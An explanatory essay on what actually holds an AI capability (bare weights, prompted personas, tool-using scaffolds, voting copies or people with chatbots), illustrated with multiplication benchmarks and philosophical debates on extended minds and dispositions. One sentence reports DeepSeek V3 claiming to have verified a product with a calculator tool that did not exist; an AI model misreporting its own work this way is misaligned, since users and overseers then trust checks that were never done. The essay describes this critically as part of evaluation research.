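# What Has the Capability: AI Models, Prompted Personas, Scaffolded Systems or Human-AI Teams

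## What are the candidates when someone says "the AI can do this"?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chatbots and software agents around such models, and people then claim that an AI can pass a bar exam, find a flaw in a program, or help a novice make something dangerous. These claims have the form "X can do Y", where X is the bearer of the capability. Disputes about them usually concern Y, such as whether the exam was fair, but X is often just as unclear. "The AI" may mean the trained numbers at the core of the program, or a character that the program plays when a prompt asks for one. It may also mean the program together with a calculator and a search engine, a group of copies working on one task, or a person using a chatbot.

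Which candidate is said to have the capability matters in practice. When a tester gives one model a calculator and its rival none, the scores show which setup did better, but not which model is better. An uplift claim is that certain people do a task better with an AI than with a stated alternative, such as web search, so testing the AI alone cannot settle it. And a law that takes effect once a model can do something dangerous has to specify whether "model" includes tools that someone may add later.

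### From weights to text

The core of a language model is a mathematical function. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe it as a mapping from a list of tokens to a list of scores, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, note that Meta's Llama 3 groups up to three digits into a single token, while Alibaba's Qwen models treat each digit as a separate token. A twelve-digit number is therefore four tokens in Llama 3 and twelve in Qwen.

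The function first replaces each token with a long row of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from other positions in the list, and another operation transforms the vector at each position separately. The function computes the scores from the last vector. Engineers call this architecture a Transformer. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what each step does to its input. Training sets them, and they do not change in ordinary use. The weights and architecture together make up the model in the narrow sense.

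A sampling procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. In the usual method, a token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, they are about 87%, 12% and 2%, so a lower temperature favours the highest-scoring token more strongly. Greedy sampling always picks the token with the highest score. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the list of tokens and runs the function again on the longer list. Each run is called a pass, and a paragraph takes a hundred or more.

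### Prompts, tools and the loop

A prompt is the text that a model starts from. Chatbot companies usually put their own text, called the system prompt, before the user's first message. It may describe a character, set rules or list the available tools. The system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but its tokens are added to the list like any others and shift the scores of all the tokens that follow. A persona is the character or role that a model takes on because of a prompt or its training.

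A model can only output tokens, so running a program or searching the web takes additional software. That software is the scaffold, also called a harness. Suppose the scaffold offers a calculator as a tool, meaning a program that it will run on the model's behalf. The loop then goes as follows:

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the user's question, a description of the calculator and the format for calling it.
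2. The model outputs a request in that format, with the two numbers filled in.
3. The scaffold recognises the request, pauses the model and runs the calculator.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the list of tokens and calls the model again.
5. The loop continues until the model outputs a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost.

Without step 3, a tool call is only text. *LLM Mental Math*, by the GitHub user sanand0 (2025), records a case where DeepSeek V3 worked through a multiplication and claimed to have checked it with a "reliable computational tool" that did not exist.

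Retrieval works by a similar loop, in which software searches a store of documents and pastes the relevant passages into the prompt. A system is a model together with its scaffold, tools, stored data and safeguards. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own list of tokens, and a company may run many thousands of instances of the same weights at once.

### Capability and performance

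A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score measures performance, which is how well something did on one test under particular conditions. A capability is what something can reliably do when set to do it. For models, Harding and Sharadin describe this as what the model would reliably succeed at if it "tried". A student who fails an exam while feverish has performed badly but may still know the subject well.

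Performance is evidence of capability, but it can make a model seem more or less capable than it is. In May 2025 sanand0 gave dozens of models seven multiplications, and no model passed the hardest, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. The answer key for that one was wrong because JavaScript had rounded the product. When sanand0 corrected the key in June 2026, three newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3) got every multiplication right on all five tries. The older models were not retested, so their failures on that item are weak evidence about what they could do.

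A score can also overstate what a model can do. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models on arithmetic and told them in the prompt not to use calculators. They could not check whether the company's software had used one anyway for the closed commercial models, so they treat those scores as upper bounds.

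### One multiplication, six candidates

One example is multiplying 314,159,265,358 by 271,828,182,845, which gives 85,397,342,226,185,298,383,510. This task is a convenient example because the answer is either right or wrong, and a simple tool can do the whole job.

**The weights in a single pass.** Strictly, one pass gives one token, and an answer of 23 digits takes about eight passes when each token holds three digits. "Single pass" here means that the model goes straight to the answer and writes no working. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, set out why this is hard. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on, and *b*₀, *b*₁ and so on. The sum for column *k* is

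*s*ₖ = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ, over all pairs with *i* + *j* = *k*.

In long multiplication, each column's total is the sum of its digit products plus the carry from the column to its right. The last digit of the total is the answer's digit in that column, and the rest carries over to the left. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers takes 144 digit products, and the fullest column needs twelve of them plus a carry that depends on every column to its right. A model that writes from left to right has to produce the leading digits before it has written any of the columns they depend on.

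Small models that answer directly tend to get close to the right product. In the test by Bolton and colleagues, Qwen3.5-2B, a model with two billion weights, got 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit problems exactly right, and its wrong answers across the whole test were off by only 1.1% on average. How accurate direct answers can be depends on what the weights have learned. Bai and colleagues trained small two-layer models on four-digit by four-digit multiplication. Training on questions and answers alone gave less than 1% accuracy, and a larger twelve-layer model did no better. When they trained the same two-layer architecture on worked solutions, gradually removing the steps until only the question and answer remained, it reached 100% accuracy without writing any steps.

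Newer models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra runs some of its layers in a loop, though OpenAI says it limited how much. Subramani found that Astra immediately answers chains of trivia questions that its predecessor mostly fails. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that, without written reasoning, the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes. Old failures at direct answering are therefore a poor guide to current models. If this setup produces the right 23 digits, the weights are the obvious candidate for what has the ability, since the setup contains little else besides a way of splitting text into tokens and a rule for picking them.

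**The model writing out its steps.** The same model can write its working before it answers: 12 × 34 is 48 plus 360, which makes 408. Each intermediate result joins the list of tokens, where later passes can read it. The written steps also lift a limit on depth. A standard Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of operations that depend on one another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to go through the written text. Writing out the steps also reduces what the model must learn. According to *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026), the memory needed for direct multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits. With written steps it stays roughly constant, because the model needs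 only single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition.

Kreitner and colleagues measured the difference on 500 multiplication problems that mixed short and long numbers. An answer counted as correct if its first 15 significant digits matched those of the true product.

| Model | Correct with little or no written reasoning | Average tokens | Correct with maximal reasoning | Average tokens |
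|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 21 | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 12 | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 101 | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 22 | 27.8% | 13,698 |

These models are from 2025, so the percentages no longer reflect the state of the field, but the comparison within each row is still informative. GPT-5 was among the weaker of the four with little reasoning and far ahead with maximal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash used more tokens than any of the others and still got most problems wrong, so being able to generate more tokens does not help every model equally. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) reports that in early 2025 the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also became much less accurate once the numbers reached ten digits.

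The numbers fit two descriptions of what has the ability now. The weights could have had it all along, with no room to use it in the earlier test. Or the ability could belong to a longer process that includes both the weights and the text they have produced.

One candidate is **the model with a persona prompt**, such as "You are an expert in numeracy". Kreitner and colleagues included this sentence in the system prompt in every run, both when GPT-5 scored 14.2% and when it scored 97.8%. Without a run that omitted it, the experiment can't show what the persona contributed. If a model succeeded only with such a prompt, one could credit the expert character, or credit the model and regard the prompt as a way of getting the model to do the task.

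A prompt can also contain the method. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model multiplied three pairs of small numbers and got one right; for 299 × 89 it gave 26,911 instead of 26,611. With a prompt that explained how to split the numbers into digits and combine the partial products, it got all three right. Three problems is a very small sample, but whoever wrote that prompt supplied part of the procedure, which a prompt that merely names a role does not do.

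**The model with a calculator.** The scaffold runs the loop described above, and a separate program does the multiplying. The model has to recognise that the question calls for the tool, copy 24 digits into the request correctly, and copy 23 digits back out. A model that could never multiply such numbers by itself may do this perfectly. The result also depends on the calculator. One built on JavaScript's ordinary numbers, which keep only about 16 digits, would return a rounded product, while one with exact whole-number arithmetic would return every digit.

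The system as a whole can take a question in English and return the product, and that is what the user sees. The calculator could multiply before anyone connected it to a language model, but it cannot read the question. Users may not know that they are using a model connected to a calculator. Bolton and colleagues note that deployed models often use tools for larger calculations.

One candidate is **several copies that vote**. For example, five instances of the model attempt the same problem, and the most common answer becomes the group's answer. The instances need some randomness, because with greedy sampling they would all be expected to give the same answer and the vote would add nothing. If each instance is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of the five is right about 68% of the time. The vote's accuracy could be higher on multiplication problems, because wrong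 products rarely agree in every digit, so two matching correct answers may be enough to win.

But independence is a strong assumption for copies of the same weights. In the test by Bolton and colleagues, when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong and right digits were both odd or both even in 92.7% of cases, against 44.4% by chance. Errors this regular may well recur across copies. If the group does reach 68% when each member reaches 60%, no single instance has the extra reliability, which comes from the weights, the number of copies and the voting rule together.

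**A person using a chatbot.** Someone decides to ask a chatbot, types in the two numbers and reads off the product. They may also check that the reply ends in 0, as it must when the last digits are 8 and 5, and that its size matches a quick estimate. Harding and Sharadin distinguish claims that a user can do something *using* a model from claims about the model. For example, a model may be unable to create malware, but inexperienced programmers may still be able to create it with the model's help. The person multiplying could probably have found the product with pencil and paper. "She can do it with the chatbot" would then be true, but it wouldn't show how much the chatbot had added.

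## Where does a language model end and its surroundings begin?

All six setups for multiplying two twelve-digit numbers can use the same weights, so anyone who says that "the model" can multiply has drawn a line between the model and its surroundings, usually without noticing. Harding and Sharadin count only the weights and architecture as the model when they define what it means for a model to be able to do something.

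### What it means for a model to "try"

The definition adapts an old idea about human ability, that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. A language model may have no intentions, so Harding and Sharadin count it as "trying" to do a task, such as addition, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. A model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries, across many instances of the task. The background conditions are everything around the model during the test, such as the prompt and the sampling rule.

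One test of whether a model is trying to do a task has two parts. The output must change when the task changes, and it must stay the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct. But if the tester changes 23 to 24, the output is still 57, so the model wasn't adding. A model that has memorised the answers to a benchmark fails similarly, because it gets unfamiliar questions wrong.

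A model can attempt a task and fail. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products were close to the right ones, so they are better explained as failed multiplication than as random digits. A refusal is not an attempt, so Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure discards refusals before counting successes. If a model refuses 90 of 100 requests and gets nine of the other ten right, its raw score is 9%, but it succeeds in 90% of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn that a model's record on such a narrow remainder is weak evidence.

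The distinction helps sort out what different interventions do. On Harding and Sharadin's account, worked examples in a prompt help get the model to try the right task, while asking for written steps makes an attempt more likely to succeed. They argue that when companies train a model on human ratings of its answers, the training mostly makes the model less likely to try to produce hate speech, say, and leaves its ability to do so intact.

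They admit that one case is awkward for them. Suppose this training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could ever get the model to try. Most people would say the ability was gone, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest fixing this by requiring that the model have some real probability of doing something that would lead to success.

### The bare function and the fixed-point rule

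Harding and Sharadin count only the core function, which maps tokens to scores, as the model. They treat the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), the sampling procedure, the system prompt, content filters and tools as background conditions, because researchers vary these things and still take themselves to be testing the same model. Some researchers read the token scores directly without sampling any text. Others have swapped the tokenizer and found that the model then did better on a set of abstract puzzles.

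They regard the choice as largely a matter of convention. Under their rule, which they call the fixed-point perspective, whatever evaluators hold constant across all evaluations of a model can count as part of the model. They add that very complex scaffolding, such as software that chains many model calls together, is better seen as a change to the architecture, which creates a new model.

The rule explains why nobody disputes that the weights belong to the model, since they stay the same while testers vary everything else. But it makes the boundary depend on evaluators' habits. If every tester kept the tokenizer from a model's training, it would count as part of the model until one of them swapped it, although nothing about the model would have changed. The rule is also somewhat circular, because listing "all evaluations of the model" requires already knowing which tests were tests of that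 model.

The fixed-point rule can even give the same weights two different boundaries. Suppose a company offers a model's weights for download and also runs them in a chat product with its own system prompt, content filter and search tool. People who download the weights can change everything else, so for them only the core function is fixed. Outside testers of the chat product can change only what they type, so for them the prompt, filter and search tool are part of the model. Harding and Sharadin would instead call a claim about the chat product a "deployment-specific" ability claim and hold constant whatever the developer controls. That seems better, but it keeps the model the same and changes the conditions, whereas the fixed-point rule changes the model.

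The point about complex scaffolding doesn't follow from the rule either, because a one-line system prompt may never change, while an elaborate agent program may change every week. Complexity is also a matter of degree, and a loop with one calculator presumably isn't complex enough to create a new model.

If so, the calculator is a background condition, which is a problem for the definition because it requires only that the model reliably succeed under *some* set of conditions. With a calculator attached, a model may return the right 23-digit product nearly every time, and its output will depend on the numbers, not the wording. By a literal reading of the definition, the bare function can then multiply twelve-digit numbers.

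Harding and Sharadin's test for trying suggests a way to tell whether the model itself is multiplying. A tester could make the scaffold return a wrong product. If the model passes it on, its output is better explained as copying the calculator's result than as multiplying. However, they limit the test to inputs that the model could meet in deployment, and a working calculator doesn't return wrong products. So whether the model "can multiply" depends on whether the tester may break the calculator. Philosophers who think that tools can be part of a mind would object to treating the calculator as mere background.

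### Can anyone test a model by itself?

A rival view is that only systems can be evaluated, so only systems should get the credit. The core function by itself is a file on a disk. To get any text out of it, someone has to choose at least a prompt and a sampling rule, and those choices affect the score. GPT-5, for example, got far more multiplication problems right with maximal written reasoning than with little. On the rival view, neither score is the model's real ability. There are two systems, and each has its own. When a company publishes a single score for a model, it is roughly the score of the best system that the company's engineers managed to build around it:

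score(*m*) ≈ max score(*s*), over all systems *s* built on the model *m*.

Recent experiments support part of this view. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether a bare model's safety scores still hold once the model runs inside a scaffold. One of the three scaffolds, map-reduce, lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. Map-reduce splits a task into parts, handles them separately and combines the results. Changing the format of otherwise identical questions moved the scores by about 5 to 20 points.

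The effect of a scaffold can also differ between models. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout in the same four scaffolds. One scaffold raised Claude to the top of the scale on one measure but had no detectable effect on GPT-4o. The whole test had a sample of only 180, so it could have missed a modest effect on GPT-4o. Both papers measured safety or alignment rather than skill at a task. Still, if a scaffold's effect typically depends on the model in this way, testers can't measure a model alone and then apply a standard correction for the scaffold.

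Every test involves a system, but this shows only that evidence about models is indirect. Nobody can time a runner without some surface to run on, yet runners still differ in speed. Also, once someone has settled which systems are allowed, the maximum in the formula above depends only on the model.

This puts the rival view closer to Harding and Sharadin's than it first appears, since they also look for the conditions in which a model does best. Both views require deciding which surroundings to allow. For example, designers of mathematics benchmarks usually rule out calculators, because otherwise any model able to use one would get nearly full marks for arithmetic.

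### Dividing the credit

One could instead accept that the whole system succeeds and ask how much of the success is due to the model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of unsolved research questions, treats this as an open problem. The question arises even when the model is given nothing but a prompt. If the prompt explains and demonstrates the whole procedure for multiplication, a model that could previously only add can multiply too. The prompt may have revealed an ability the model already had, or the model may have learned a new one from it. Harding and Sharadin's definition doesn't distinguish these cases, because in both the model reliably succeeds under some conditions. The survey warns that people can overestimate models if they don't tell the two apart.

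For tools, the survey suggests using methods from game theory that divide a joint gain among the parties that produced it. One is the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which they could join. Suppose a model alone gets 20% of multiplications right, the model with a calculator gets 98%, and the calculator alone gets 0% because it can't read the question. The Shapley value then credits 59 percentage points to the model and 39 to the calculator.

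- If the model joins first, it adds 20 points and the calculator adds 78.
- If the calculator joins first, it adds nothing and the model adds 98.

The averages are 59 points for the model and 39 for the calculator. Another concept, the core, allows any division in which no party or group gets less than it could achieve alone. Here the model's share can be anything from 20 to 98 points.

The survey leaves open which concept suits language models. Another difficulty is that the Shapley value doesn't track which part performs the task. Suppose a newer model gets 98% with or without the calculator. The model's share is all 98 points and the calculator's is zero, even if the calculator still does every multiplication when connected.

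### Naming the bearer and the conditions

A pluralist would say that weights, chat products and people with chatbots can all have capabilities, so there is no need to find a single correct boundary. On this view, a claim is clear enough if it states what has the capability and under what conditions. "GPT-5 can multiply" would become something like "GPT-5, with maximal written reasoning and an instruction not to use a calculator, got the first 15 digits right on 97.8% of 500 problems".

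*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* similarly asks researchers to state what they mean by "capability", because the word can mean several things. A capability for addition, for example, can mean that a model gives correct answers over a stated range of inputs, such as all whole numbers. It can also mean that a circuit inside the network performs addition, whether or not that circuit is active when the model answers a question. A third meaning is a hidden factor, like those that psychologists infer from batteries of tests, that explains why some models score higher than others. A model could contain an addition circuit and still give wrong sums, so two researchers could report opposite findings about the same model and both be right. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* asks researchers who make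 alignment claims in papers to list the deployed configurations that their evidence supports.

Pluralism can make claims too narrow, though. A claim that covers only the exact setup of one test describes a performance, not a capability. A useful claim has to cover cases that nobody has tried, so it should also specify what may vary, such as the wording of the question or the length of the numbers. Pluralism alone also doesn't settle which of several true claims matters for a given decision.

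### Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2

Two products Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 illustrate the disagreement. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they "are the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference between the two.

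In most Claude applications, queries flagged by Fable 5.2's cybersecurity safeguards go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and those flagged by its biology safeguards go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Someone who selects Fable 5.2 and asks about a software flaw may therefore get an answer from different weights.

By Harding and Sharadin's definition, Fable and Mythos have the same general capabilities. Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case, in which a perfect content filter stops every harmful output. The model keeps its general ability and lacks only the ability to do the harmful thing as deployed, because the filter "masks" it. Similarly, a person can still break vases in general, even if thick bubble wrap stops them from breaking a particular one. An answer from Opus 4.8 is not evidence about whether Fable's own weights could produce it. The conclusion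 would be different if Anthropic had trained refusals into Fable's weights, because Harding and Sharadin count a retrained model as a new model, even though users might see much the same refusals.

Anthropic's own wording mostly fits this account. The product page describes the model's cybersecurity "capabilities" as advanced enough for serious misuse and the safeguards as limiting its "performance". For the previous version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 "two configurations" of one model. It credits both with the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released, although Fable's safeguards block some cyber work. The system card for 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, similarly attributes the operational problems that expert teams had while using Mythos to "specific product surfaces and tool use", and not necessarily to the model's capability.

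Under the fixed-point rule, whether Fable and Mythos are one model or two depends on who is testing them. Members of the public can't switch off Fable's safeguards, so the safeguards are constant in every test they run, and Fable and Mythos count as two models. Anthropic can vary the safeguards, so for Anthropic, Fable and Mythos count as one model.

If only systems have capabilities, Fable and Mythos differ in capability, and by how much depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Anthropic reports nearly the same score for Fable (74.6%) and Mythos (75.3%). *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports a wider gap of 5.1 points between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on the benchmark Terminal-Bench, because cyber safeguards interfered with tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. It also recounts that users of Fable 5 complained in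 July that it had become "dumber". Outside testers then showed that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, so the users were right that the system had got worse, even though the model was the same.

A pluralist would claim that the shared weights, running with Mythos's safeguards, scored 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, a test named after the public catalogue of known software flaws. They would make a separate claim about the cybersecurity capability of Fable 5.2 as released to the public, for which the benchmark table on Anthropic's product page has no score. In the table's cybersecurity and protein-design rows, the column headed "Fable 5.2" holds figures marked "Mythos 5.2", so a reader who looked only at the heading would credit the public product with scores that Anthropic measured on the restricted one.

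## Can tools and notes outside a thing be part of what has the ability?

Harding and Sharadin treat an attached calculator as a background condition. Philosophers have long had a similar debate about whether a person's notebook or instrument can be part of what remembers or works something out. Most of them wanted to know what a mind is. We can claim that X can do Y without settling that question, so only some of their arguments apply here.

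### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape by pressing a button or by imagining it turned. Clark and Chalmers cite measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio showing that a quarter turn takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select it, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the head. Players often press the button just to see whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. The implant's work would seem to be part of the player's thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently because it is outside the skull.

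Under the parity principle in philosophy, something outside the head is part of thinking when it does a job that we would readily call part of thinking if it were done inside the head. One of Clark and Chalmers's examples is long multiplication with pen and paper.

Clark and Chalmers then extend their argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, and they argue that Otto likewise believed it before he opened his notebook. They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street,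 and only the notebooks explain the difference. The philosopher Gertler considers this claim about beliefs more contentious than the one about processes.

Not every notebook would qualify. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there.

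They call the fourth condition arguable, because people may pick up some beliefs without consciously accepting them. Someone who looks up an address once in a guidebook does not come close to meeting the first condition.

One objection is that a mind consists of what a person can bring to any task anywhere, which excludes a pocket calculator. Clark and Chalmers agree that this portable core is worth studying, but they think portability matters only because it makes a resource reliable, and someone who always carried a calculator could rely on it too. Brains also fail sometimes, such as when people are asleep or drunk.

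Clark and Chalmers also point out that taking the tool away makes the whole system less competent, just as removing part of the brain would. But this loss doesn't show that the tool is part of what has the ability. Unplugging a computer stops it from multiplying, yet nobody counts the wall socket as part of what multiplies.

### Being connected and being a part

The socket illustrates what Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, call the coupling-constitution fallacy, the mistake of treating whatever is connected to something as part of it. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The nerves that make a muscle contract are connected to the muscle without being part of it.

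Adams and Aizawa argue that whether a process is part of thinking depends on what kind of process it is. They propose that thinking must involve "non-derived" content. A stop sign's content is derived, because it means "stop" only by human agreement. The content of a pattern of firing neurons is non-derived, because nobody agreed on what the pattern should mean. The words in Otto's notebook have derived content, since their meaning also depends on agreement.

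They also argue that brains process information by different principles from tools. Part of their evidence is that devices such as personal computers and mobile phones could not process language or recognise faces in varied conditions. Such devices now do both, although they may still do so differently from a brain.

In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies that he never meant that a pencil thinks. A single neuron in a monkey's visual system doesn't think it sees a spiral either, but it is part of a system that sees one. Clark is asking when something becomes part of a larger system, and he holds that the right kind of connection can make it so. Even if only some things are suitable as parts, he adds, it is hard to see what besides connection could determine which system a part belongs to.

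Another objection accepts Clark and Chalmers's focus on what a thing does rather than where it is. Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, argues that human memory reconstructs what it recalls and helps regulate what a person believes, and that Otto's notebook does neither. If so, the notebook doesn't do the same job as Inga's memory.

Much of this matters less for capabilities. A calculator can multiply whether or not that counts as thinking, and its answer can be right even if its symbols have derived content. The point about connection still applies, because being able to call a calculator doesn't by itself make the calculator part of the model. Clark's point also applies, because the calculator can still be part of a larger system that multiplies.

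### A cockpit that remembers

Edwin Hutchins, who observed more than 100 flights from airliner cockpits, studied such a larger system. His paper *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes how the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 prepares to land. As the plane slows, the crew must extend flaps and slats, movable surfaces that let the wing hold the plane up at lower speeds. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight.

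1. The pilot who isn't flying reads the weight from a display and opens a booklet at the card for that weight. The card for 122,000 pounds lists 227 knots with everything retracted, 177 with only the slats out, and so on down to a landing speed of 128 with the flaps fully out.
2. Both pilots slide small pointers, called speed bugs, to these speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials. They usually do this 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while they have time.
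3. Later, when the needle nears a bug, the pilot who is flying calls for the next wing setting, and the other pilot moves the lever.

Once the bugs are set, neither pilot has to recall the speeds or even read the numbers on the dial. On the final approach, an orange bug marks the target speed. It happens to be about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of it, the plane is within five knots of the target.

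Hutchins concludes that speed bugs are part of how the cockpit remembers, and that they don't improve any pilot's memory. He suspects that the pilots partly remember the speeds in the ordinary way, but claims that the cockpit's memory is "not made primarily of pilot memory".

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind. Hutchins attributes the ability to the cockpit as a whole, including the pilots and their instruments, so he doesn't need to show that a pointer on a dial is part of anyone's mind. His approach seems better for capability claims, because an observer can check whether the crew changes the wing settings at the right speeds. It also helps explain failures. If the crew opens the booklet to the page for the wrong weight, every speed they copy from it will be wrong, however good their memories are.

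### Searle's room

The philosopher John Searle denied that such a larger system would understand anything. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

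The systems reply is that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole room, with its rulebook, scratch paper and stock of symbols, understands Chinese. Searle responds by imagining that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. He argues that the whole system would then be inside the man, who still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't either.

That inference doesn't follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A man's heart may weigh 300 grams, for example, though he weighs far more. Searle considers a version of this objection in which the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But the dispute is precisely about whether following enough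 such rules could amount to understanding.

None of this counts against the room's ability to answer questions in Chinese, which Searle grants at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains his narrow conclusion that a program can make a computer appear to understand language but can't make it really understand. His argument therefore applies directly if "can do Y" means "can understand a story", but is irrelevant if it means "can answer questions about the story correctly".

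The memorising step is still useful for thinking about ability. At first the man can answer only with the rulebook, so the ability belongs to the man and the book together. Once he has memorised the rules, he can answer without it, and the ability is his, even if he understands no more than before. Training a model on a set of documents until it can answer from its weights alone makes a similar change, but attaching the documents as a database does not.

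### The key and the lock

A disposition is how something would behave in suitable circumstances. For instance, glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes "ability" and "capability" among the words people have used for dispositions, so a dispute about where dispositions lie is also relevant to capabilities.

Philosophers disagree about whether dispositions must be intrinsic. Any perfect duplicate of a thing shares its intrinsic properties. Being male is intrinsic in this sense, but being a brother is extrinsic, because it depends on someone else. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, and Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, sets out her case to reject it. One of McKitrick's examples, taken from Sydney Shoemaker, is a key that can open a certain door. If someone changes the lock, the key can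 no longer open that door, although the key itself hasn't changed. Similarly, a city stops being vulnerable to air attack when someone builds a perfect defence system outside it.

Park replies that the key never lost its disposition, because it would still open the door if someone put the old lock back, just as untouched glass would break if struck. The key's shape and solidity explain what it does to a lock, and Park thinks an extra, extrinsic disposition would explain nothing more.

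This reply needs a limit that Park's definition doesn't obviously supply. If putting the old lock back is allowed, fitting a new lock made to match the key should be allowed too, and then every key can open every door. Separating general abilities from specific ones also removes some of the disagreement. Someone can be able to break vases in general but unable to break the one in bubble wrap, and in the same way the key can still turn locks of a certain shape even though it can't open this door today.

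Suppose a model answers questions about a company's contracts correctly only when it is connected to a database of them. Two servers run identical copies of the model's weights, but only one is connected to the database. On McKitrick's view, the connected copy could have an ability that the other lacks, and could lose it without any change to its weights. On Park's view, both copies have the same disposition to answer when connected, and they keep it when the database is disconnected. Park's view has the same problem as Harding and Sharadin's definition, because with a helpful enough database, almost any model could be said to know almost anything.

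David Lewis, who held that all dispositions are intrinsic, described a more helpful possibility in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). Two things can each be disposed to respond to the other and produce the response together. The database is disposed to return the right clause when the search software queries it, and the model is disposed to use that clause in an answer. Together they can answer a question that neither could answer alone. This fits the way Hutchins credits the cockpit, and it doesn't require the database to be part of the model.

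Under Clark and Chalmers's conditions, the database could count as part of what has the ability if the model nearly always consulted it, could easily access it and accepted what it found. Adams and Aizawa would object that the model merely uses it. Either way, the contents matter as much as they did for Twin Otto, because if someone changes a date in the database, the same weights will give a different answer.

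### Testing three kinds of aid

Five practical tests follow from these arguments: whether the aid is always available, whether it can move with the model, whether another user would have it, whether the model controls it, and what deserves the credit for success. The table applies them to a calculator call, a retrieval store, and a memory file where a model leaves notes for later sessions. The answers describe typical setups, and a particular product may differ.

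| Test | Calculator call | Retrieval store | Memory file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always available? | Only where the scaffold offers it | Only while connected, and the search may miss the right passage | In every session, if the scaffold loads it |
| Portable? | Yes, any exact calculator will do | Often not, if the documents are private | Yes, though another model could use it too |
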